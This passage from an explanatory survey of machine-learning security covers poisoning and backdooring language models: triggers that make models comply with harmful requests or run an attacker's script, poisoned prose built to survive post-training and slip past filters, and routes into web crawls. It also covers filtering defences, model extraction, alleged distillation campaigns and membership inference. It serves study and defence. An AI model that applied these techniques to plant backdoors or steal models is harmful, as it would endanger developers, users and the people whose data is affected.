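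*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes the same method for language models. Starting with a clean set of instructions and responses, the attacker inserts a trigger *t* into some instructions *x* to get *x* ⊕ *t*, and pairs each of these with the desired response. The model is then trained on the clean and poisoned examples together. In the paper's experiment, the trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", inserted at a random position in a harmful request, and the desired response was to comply. The clean set contained the same harmful requests without the word, each paired with a refusal.

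Besides disguising the attack, those matching refusals may make it more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. They argue that the first training set left it unclear whether the patch or the digit's shape determined the label 7, and that the clean digits ruled out the shape.

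### Getting poison into web-scale data

In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the model, but an outsider has to get poisoned examples into somebody else's dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do this and examined 10 popular datasets.

The first attack works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the images afresh. When domains on the list expire, an attacker can buy them and serve new images to everyone who later downloads the dataset. The paper estimated that controlling 0.01% of either of two large image collections would cost $60. The second attack takes advantage of Wikipedia's predictable snapshot schedule. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied gets into the snapshot even if a moderator removes it minutes later. The paper estimated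 that such edits could reach up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. According to the paper, there was no known real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

They also contributed a patch to the most popular download tool to support integrity checks, and proposed taking snapshots in random order or after a delay. Language model developers now take most of their text from general web crawls, however, and Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked whether an attacker could poison training data through comment sections.

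One study found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. When the researchers replaced real comments with poison in stored copies of the pages, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion to plain text. Of those pages, 5.5% then passed the language and quality filters that Dolma 3 uses. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempted pages would end up as poisoned documents in the corpus, so an attacker who wants 250 of them would have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes that feasible, though the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page that has comments. Poisoning through advertisements, which also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, failed completely because the text that crawlers extract does not include the advertisements' content.

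### The 250-document study

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The study tested whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters.

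The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their original amount of text, which made eight set-ups in total. For each set-up, they made versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text, and they trained every version three times, producing 72 models.

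Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, whereas a backdoor that bypasses safety training shows up only after that training has been added.

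The researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. At the end of training, the increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

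The timing supports the idea of a threshold. According to Anthropic's published charts, the larger models began writing gibberish a little over halfway through training when there were 250 poisoned documents, and about a quarter of the way through when there were 500. In both cases, they had been trained on roughly 125 poisoned documents by then, more than the 100-document runs contained in total.

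The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more data, so their ability to learn from fewer examples might have offset the extra dilution. This is probably not the whole explanation, because when models of the same size were trained on half or double the data, the gibberish still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, gave stronger evidence. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

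The study has clear limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the largest model was small by commercial standards. Most importantly, the pretraining backdoors in this study did not survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Further training on clean text also weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, though slowly.

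### Counts, percentages and growing datasets

If 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a model of any size, building a larger model is not by itself a defence. It would be one if the attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training tokens. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, that would take about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

A larger training set may even help the attacker. If he has put 1,000 poisoned pages on the web and a developer's crawl is a random sample of it, a crawl of 10% of the web collects about 100 of his pages, too few in the study above. A crawl of 25% collects about 250. The poisoned share of the data is the same in both crawls, so they would be equally at risk if the attack's success depended on that share, but only the larger crawl is vulnerable if it depends on the number of poisoned pages.

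This reasoning applies to backdoors, not to a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on increasing shares of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. If the training loss depended smoothly on that share, the power would generally be 2, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage a hundredfold. They derived smaller powers in a simplified linear model with many rare but extreme data points. In one setting of that model the power is 0.6, so the same cut would reduce the damage only about fourfold.

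It is also easy to overstate the number 250. Follow-up studies found quite different thresholds, depending on the behaviour and the trigger:

| Study | Stage of training | Attacker's behaviour | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish after a rare string | 250 sufficient, 100 not |
| *MetaBackdoor* (2026) | Fine-tuning | Triggered by the length of the input | 90 gave 91.43% average success |
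| *SilentCall* (2026) | Fine-tuning | A hidden call to an outside tool | None of the runs below 750 reached 90% success |

*SilentCall*, which covers 161 training runs, reports that a backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned examples to work, even where they made up 49% of the data. The count, not the percentage, again predicted success. But once poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

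Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up a trait from the outputs of another model with the same starting parameters, even when those outputs look unrelated to the trait. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German, even after more training on them. A copy trained on these lists and 100,000 from other users, which the model had written without the German instruction, answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. In this case, one cannot predict the result from the number or percentage of poisoned examples without knowing what the clean data looks like.

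### Backdoors that survive post-training

The main reason to discount the 250-document result was that its backdoors did not last, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found some that do in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker could replace that script at any time.

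The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, and only stated that the trigger calls for the command. For the largest model, with file paths containing "anthropic" as the trigger, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts after all the clean training, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. The researchers suggest that clean training replaces learned responses but does not correct false beliefs.

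A prompt counts as a success in these percentages if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. With a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, success fell to 10.5%. With far fewer poisoned documents (2,500), it was 1.4%, measured in a single training run. That is still ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study. An attacker who needs only one agent among thousands to issue the command might still accept that success rate.

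It is unclear how model size affects poisoning. For the file path trigger, Hu and colleagues saw the attack's success rate rise from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over another, for example Boeing over Airbus, and found the opposite trend. After post-training, about 40% of the poison's effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. The two studies used different models, behaviours and training recipes, so neither trend is safe to extend to commercial systems.

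### Filtering and provenance

A developer can try to remove poison before training. One method, spectral signatures, runs all examples with a given label through a trained network and finds the direction in which their internal representations vary most. Examples at the far end of that direction are suspect because the trigger tends to set them apart. Another method screens text for improbable strings. Both methods rely on poisoned examples differing detectably from clean ones, and Hu and colleagues deliberately used prose documents to try to evade such filters.

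A good filter is also less useful than it sounds when an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. If the filter catches 90% of them, the attacker can post 2,500 instead of 250. Under the 0.1% rule, the attacker would have to post 1.55 million instead of 155,000. Clean text is plentiful in pretraining, so developers can use strict filters even if they wrongly discard some of it, but catching nearly all the poison is difficult. A filter that judges one batch at a time can also pass data that has no effect until it is combined with the rest of the training set, as the German lists show.

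Synthetic rewriting, in which a language model paraphrases web text before training, unintentionally filters out some poisoned text. Graf and colleagues found that it destroyed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. Rewriting would probably weaken the attack in the 250-document study but do much less against one written as plausible prose.

Developers can use provenance checks to examine where data came from and whether it has changed. A dataset's publisher can store a cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of each file so that downloaders can reject any file that no longer matches. This protects against attackers who buy expired domains and replace the files hosted there, as long as the original file was harmless when the publisher made the fingerprint. Preferring reputable websites also helps, but strangers can post in their comment sections, so the developer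 would have to track the origin of each passage on a page.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It adds that attackers' main difficulty was always getting material into a dataset, not the number of documents. That seems right for an attacker with one web page, but it is less reassuring when automated comments could reach hundreds of thousands of pages.

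### Robust estimation

Other defences limit what poison can do once it gets through, as the median does. A common technique is truncation, which caps the influence of extreme examples. According to Halder and colleagues, a low cap weakens the poison but also discards what the model could have learned from rare, legitimate examples, while a high cap keeps both. A language model has to learn from rare examples, since most names and facts appear only a few times in its training data. But 250 documents about an obscure town and 250 about a trigger can look much alike to a robust estimator.

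Voting gives a stronger guarantee. The defender splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and returns the majority answer. Each poisoned example can corrupt only the model trained on it, so it can change at most one vote. If 700 of 1,001 models vote for one answer and 301 for another, the attacker needs at least 200 poisoned examples to change the result. But each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, which is too little to build a competitive language model.

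### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Customers who receive a trained model may have no access to its training data, but they can still look for the trigger. For an image classifier, one method searches, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every clean image. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, that patch may be a trigger. This method relies on the trigger being a patch. In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the input, so there is no string or patch to recover. Customers can also fine-tune the model on clean data or prune suspicious neurons, but Souly and colleagues note in their review of defences that clean fine-tuning can be ineffective for large models.

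*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that a model can contain a backdoor no practical test can find. Its general construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest trainer adds a step that reads certain fine details of the input as a message and its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker can add a valid signature to any input by changing it slightly. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and honest models differ would require forging a signature.

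An inspector who can read the model's program would see the signature check, so that construction defeats only black-box tests. The paper gives a stronger construction for certain simple learners that start from random numbers. The trainer draws those numbers from a secretly skewed distribution, and telling them apart from honestly drawn ones is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. If they are right, even someone with all the parameters and training data could not find the backdoor efficiently.

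The proof rules out a general test that certifies any model as clean. It assumes that the attacker trains the model, so it applies to a customer who buys a model from an untrusted supplier. It does not show that someone who can only add documents to a web crawl could plant such a backdoor, or that cruder backdoors are hard to find.

A defender can also monitor what the model does instead of looking for the trigger. An agent with Hu and colleagues' backdoor still has to issue the attacker's command, and the software around it can block unknown downloads or ask a person first. *SilentCall* reports a series of checks that detected every attack in its test, with a false positive rate of 1.73%. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 legitimate calls a day would set off about 173 false alarms daily.

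## Model extraction and inference about training data

Evasion and poisoning make a model give wrong answers. Other attacks leave the answers unchanged and take something from the owner. People use "stealing a model" for four different acts. An attacker can copy the file of parameters from the computer that stores it. He can send the model inputs and work out the parameters from the outputs. He can train his own model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. Or he can use the answers to learn about the people or documents in the training data. A defence against one of these acts often does nothing against the others. For example, encrypting the file doesn't stop anyone from querying the model, and an employee with access to the file can copy it even if queries are limited.

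Weight theft, which means copying the file that holds a model's parameters, gives the thief the exact model. The thief can then run it without paying, compute gradients for evasion attacks and train away its refusals. After Meta began sharing its LLaMA language models with approved researchers in February 2023, somebody posted the parameters on a public forum within about a week. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to get such a file, including stealing passwords and bribing staff. The size of the file helps the defender a little. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which would take more than two days to copy out at 10 megabytes a second, so a company that caps its outgoing traffic has some time to notice.

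### Solving for the parameters

An outsider who can only send queries can sometimes recover the parameters exactly, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Their simplest attack is on logistic regression. With two features, that model returns the confidence value

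*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)))

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights and *b* is the bias. The attacker undoes the outer function by computing ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which leaves the plain sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. Each query then yields one linear equation.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Output *p* | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *b* = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | *w*₁ + *b* = 3 |
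| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | *w*₂ + *b* = 0 |

The bias is 1 and the weights are 2 and −1. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, and random inputs will almost always work.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services and then attacked those models as an outsider would. On Amazon's service, they extracted one logistic regression model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries. Each copy matched its original on every input tested. Google at the time let model owners charge others for queries, at a minimum of $0.50 per thousand. At that price, 1,485 queries would cost about 74 cents.

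A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of tests on single features and gives the same confidence value to all inputs that end up on the same branch. Equation solving therefore does not work on it, but an attacker can use the confidence value to identify the branch. The attacker changes one feature at a time, and when the value changes, he learns that the tree tests that feature and roughly where the threshold is. On the service BigML, extracting one tree this way took 1,150 queries, and extracting another took 4,013.

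The obvious countermeasure is to return only the predicted class. Suppose the model in the example now returns "yes" when *p* is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise. With *x*₁ at 0, the answer is "yes" at *x*₂ = 0 and "no" at *x*₂ = 4. The attacker tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer flips, and repeats. After 12 halvings, he has located the flip at *x*₂ = 1 to within 0.001. The same search with *x*₁ at 1 finds a flip at *x*₂ = 3. These two points determine the line 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1 = 0, which separates "yes" from "no". Finding it takes 28 queries, compared with three when the model returned confidence values. The attacker can then predict essentially every label, but not the confidence values, because doubling the weights and the bias would change those values without moving the line.

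For larger models, Tramèr and colleagues found that label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation solving and produced copies that agreed with the target on more than 99% of the input space. With 100 times as many queries, an attack that cost 74 cents would cost $74. Hiding the confidence values may therefore deter somebody who wants to save on query charges, but it is unlikely to deter somebody who wants to get fraudulent transactions past a bank's detector.

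### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it gives the right answer, and its fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original, even when the original is wrong. Suppose the original classifies 90 of 100 emails correctly as spam or legitimate. A copy that makes the same ten mistakes has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A copy that makes ten different mistakes also has 90% accuracy, but it disagrees with the original on 20 emails, so its fidelity is 80%.

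A company that wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy and may not need to reproduce the original's errors. A spammer is looking for those errors, so he needs fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues aimed for fidelity and measured it both on ordinary test data and on inputs drawn at random from the whole feature space. The two measures can differ considerably, because ordinary inputs may occupy a small part of the space, and a copy can match the original there but behave quite differently elsewhere.

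### The last layer of a production language model

Nobody has published a way to solve for all the parameters of a commercial large language model, but most of the information about the last layer can be recovered because that layer is linear. At each step, the model computes a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is far larger than *h*, the scores follow a pattern that reveals information about the matrix. In a toy model with two hidden numbers, *a* and *c*, and three tokens with the scores *a*, *c* and *a* + *c*, the third score is always the sum of the other two, so all the score lists lie in one plane. An attacker who collects enough of them can see that *h* is 2 and can infer most of what there is to know about the matrix from the plane's position.

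*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this to models behind OpenAI's API. The API returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token, so the attackers could bring each token into that list in turn. For under $20, they recovered the entire last-layer matrix of two small models, ada and babbage, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed. They also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had approved the test in advance, and afterwards both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

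Queries cannot determine the matrix uniquely, because a different matrix, paired with correspondingly different hidden states, would give the same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to reduce this ambiguity. The model rescales its hidden states so that they lie on a sphere, which makes the scores lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting that ellipsoid leaves only a rotation undetermined. The paper also examines the model one layer deeper, where the shape of the recovered states can reveal that the model passes its information through a narrow stage. That describes part of the design but does not come close to providing that layer's parameters. A company that wants to copy a rival model's capabilities has had a much easier route.

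### The distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026

To distil a model, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" on the replies. In the notation used earlier, the teacher's answer *f*(*x*) replaces the label *y* in the loss. The student can have a different size and design, and the developer learns nothing about the teacher's parameters. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorised from adversarial distillation. The dispute is about permission, since AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

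In 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled the industry with its cheap R1 model, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies were using "third-party routers" to get around its access restrictions. OpenAI also wrote in the letter that the companies had moved from collecting chains of reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and preference training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

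Eleven days later, Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which provided a reward signal for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model partway through MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

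The alleged numbers then grew. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026 to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude. The table combines the February statement with the later figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

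| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before 23 February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | before 23 February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before 23 February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
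| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

The rows cover different periods, so they don't give a ranking. The alleged methods are more informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Alibaba's operators added to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and used the results to fine-tune the Qwen models. Moonshot allegedly passed about 300,000 of its customers' queries to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. If that is true, it also harmed those customers, who never agreed to have a second company read their queries.

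The US government also made the accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had done this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

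Moonshot denied the accusations that followed the July release of its Kimi K3 model, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, a Romanian version of a CNN report. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and without legal basis. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

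Outsiders cannot easily judge these accusations. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Only the companies and agencies involved can see that evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest and has long campaigned for export controls on chips. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers who defended Moonshot in July pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, and the discrepancy does not refute the rest of the advisory, but it is a reason not to take every detail on trust.

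Some evidence comes from third parties. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its replies, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This fits distillation, but it could also result from training on the many conversations with Claude that people have posted on the web. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents in November 2026 and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. That finding makes large distillation campaigns more plausible, but it can't confirm any particular count.

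None of these sources measures how much the student models gained. A student can learn only from the answers its teacher model gives, and Claude's safety classifiers block advanced requests for cyberattacks. The Decoder, a technology site, suggests this may be why Kimi K3 trailed far behind leading American models on cyber exploits, despite matching them on standard benchmarks. The exploit tests were run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. Kimi K3 could equally have been weak at exploits for reasons unrelated to the blocked requests.

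### Theft or breach of terms

The accusations combine opening accounts under false pretences, using a service in ways its terms forbid, and training on its answers. Only the last is properly called distillation. Anthropic's February statement describes the campaigns as violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the agencies' advisory also refers to terms of use. The Reuters report states that distillation is not illegal. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that existing US export controls do not cover it either.

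US officials have been vaguer about where theft begins. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials warned that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote the same month that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft".

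Breach of terms seems a better-supported charge than theft if the accounts were what Anthropic says they were, though a court might disagree. To show theft, the company has to identify something it kept private and the copier took. That is difficult with answers it sold to anyone who paid. It is easier with reasoning it deliberately hides, so using tricks to extract that reasoning looks more like taking a trade secret.

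The accused can also reply that American companies trained on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors over pirated books. This suggests the accusers are inconsistent, but it has no bearing on whether 24,000 accounts were fraudulent.

### Making copying harder

Rate limits work best against an attacker who has one account and needs many queries. They do not protect the two-feature model, which an attacker can extract with three queries. They also do little against a large network of accounts. The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole campaign, which a busy developer could reach through legitimate use. At its peak, the Alibaba operation sent almost 3 million requests a day from over 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 each. A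 limit low enough to stop that would also block many paying customers.

Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts. A single prompt asking for expert data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations sent at synchronised times from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods are suspicious. The agencies advise companies to compare each account's usage with what the customer pays for, to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and to share their findings. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That would spoil the distillers' training data, but an honest customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

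The other general approach is to return less information. If the lender or bank behind the two-feature model rounded its outputs to two decimal places, the attacker would see 0.73, 0.95 and 0.50, and would compute a bias of 0.99 and weights of 1.95 and −0.99, so the copy would be nearly as good. Rounding to one decimal place hinders the attacker more, because 0.953 becomes 1.0, which corresponds to an infinite score. The attacker then has to look for inputs with middling outputs, which puts him about halfway to the label-only attack. Rounding therefore forces him to make more queries, but it also deprives honest customers of precision they may have been paying for.

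For language models, the information worth hiding is the reasoning. EconoTimes reports that in October Anthropic claimed its new safeguards had, in early results, cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and some developers had to rewrite their software. These are the company's own figures, and distillers had had little time to adapt. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a late-November article in Tom's Hardware, offers slight support, reporting second-hand that hidden reasoning was causing DeepSeek difficulty. It also blames reduced access to chips for Chinese models falling behind, so it would be wrong to credit the safeguards alone.

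Attackers also move to whatever is easier. According to Infobae's account of the September report, Zhipu first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too difficult and turned to an older one. A distiller can also avoid the provider by buying records of other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that bought conversations are the harder problem. Safeguards against suspicious accounts cannot catch these conversations, because they were genuine when they took place.

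A watermark may help a provider prove that its model was copied, though it does not prevent the copying. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that, which chance does not explain. The bias can carry over into a student model trained on the watermarked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues could detect such training with high confidence even when watermarked text made up only 5% of the student's training data. Paraphrasing the text before training would weaken the signal, and the provider still has to persuade others that its secret test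 is sound.

### Learning about the training data

The remaining attacks target the records in the training set. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was used in training. If the training set consists of patients at an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, such as a person's age and prescriptions, and uses the model to infer the rest, such as a diagnosis. Model inversion works backwards from an output to an input that would produce it, such as a face that a recognition model assigns to a given name. Verbatim extraction means getting a generative model to reproduce training text word for word.

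An attacker can correctly infer something about a person even when the model has not leaked that person's record. If a model has learned that smokers tend to have lung disease, an attacker can use it to guess the health of any smoker, including one whose records the developer never had. Similarly, a face reconstructed by model inversion may be an average that resembles no single photograph. The harm from including a person's record in the training data is what an attacker can learn from the model beyond what he could have learned from one trained without that record.

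Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so a low loss suggests membership, but some records are easy and have a low loss anyway. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) therefore train many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and compare the target model's loss on the record with the losses in each group. For example, suppose the loss averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the models trained on the record, and 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the others. If the losses in both groups are normally distributed, a target loss of 0.4 is about 109 times as likely for a member as for a non-member.

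### Why false positives matter most

The same 2022 paper argued that researchers had been wrong to measure success by average accuracy over an equal mix of members and non-members. In a test on 10,000 of each, an attack that flags 6,000 members and 4,000 non-members is right 60% of the time, but 40% of the people it flags are non-members, so it doesn't identify any particular member with confidence. An attack that flags ten members and nobody else is right only 50.05% of the time, yet it identifies those ten people with near certainty.

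Outside a laboratory, few of the people an attacker tests are usually in the training data, so false positives can far outnumber correct flags. Suppose a clinic's training data includes 1,000 of a city's million inhabitants. An attack with a 60% true-positive rate and a 40% false-positive rate would flag 600 patients and 399,600 other people. An attack with rates of 10% and 0.1% would flag 100 patients and 999 others, so about one flag in 11 would be correct. The useful measure of an attack is therefore its true-positive rate at a low fixed false-positive rate, commonly 0.1% or less.

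### Evidence from large language models

Early claims of successful membership inference against language models often relied on tests that compared older text from the training data with text written after training ended. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that clues such as dates in the text could separate the two groups better than the attacks did, without consulting the model, so the attacks may have been detecting a document's age rather than whether the model had trained on it.

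Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own reference models, of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on a common collection of web text. The attack worked only weakly, with an AUC below 0.7 in realistic settings. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. Many decisions about individual documents also changed so much with the randomness of training that they were no better than coin flips. A language model is usually trained on each document only once or a few times, among billions of others, so most documents leave little trace.

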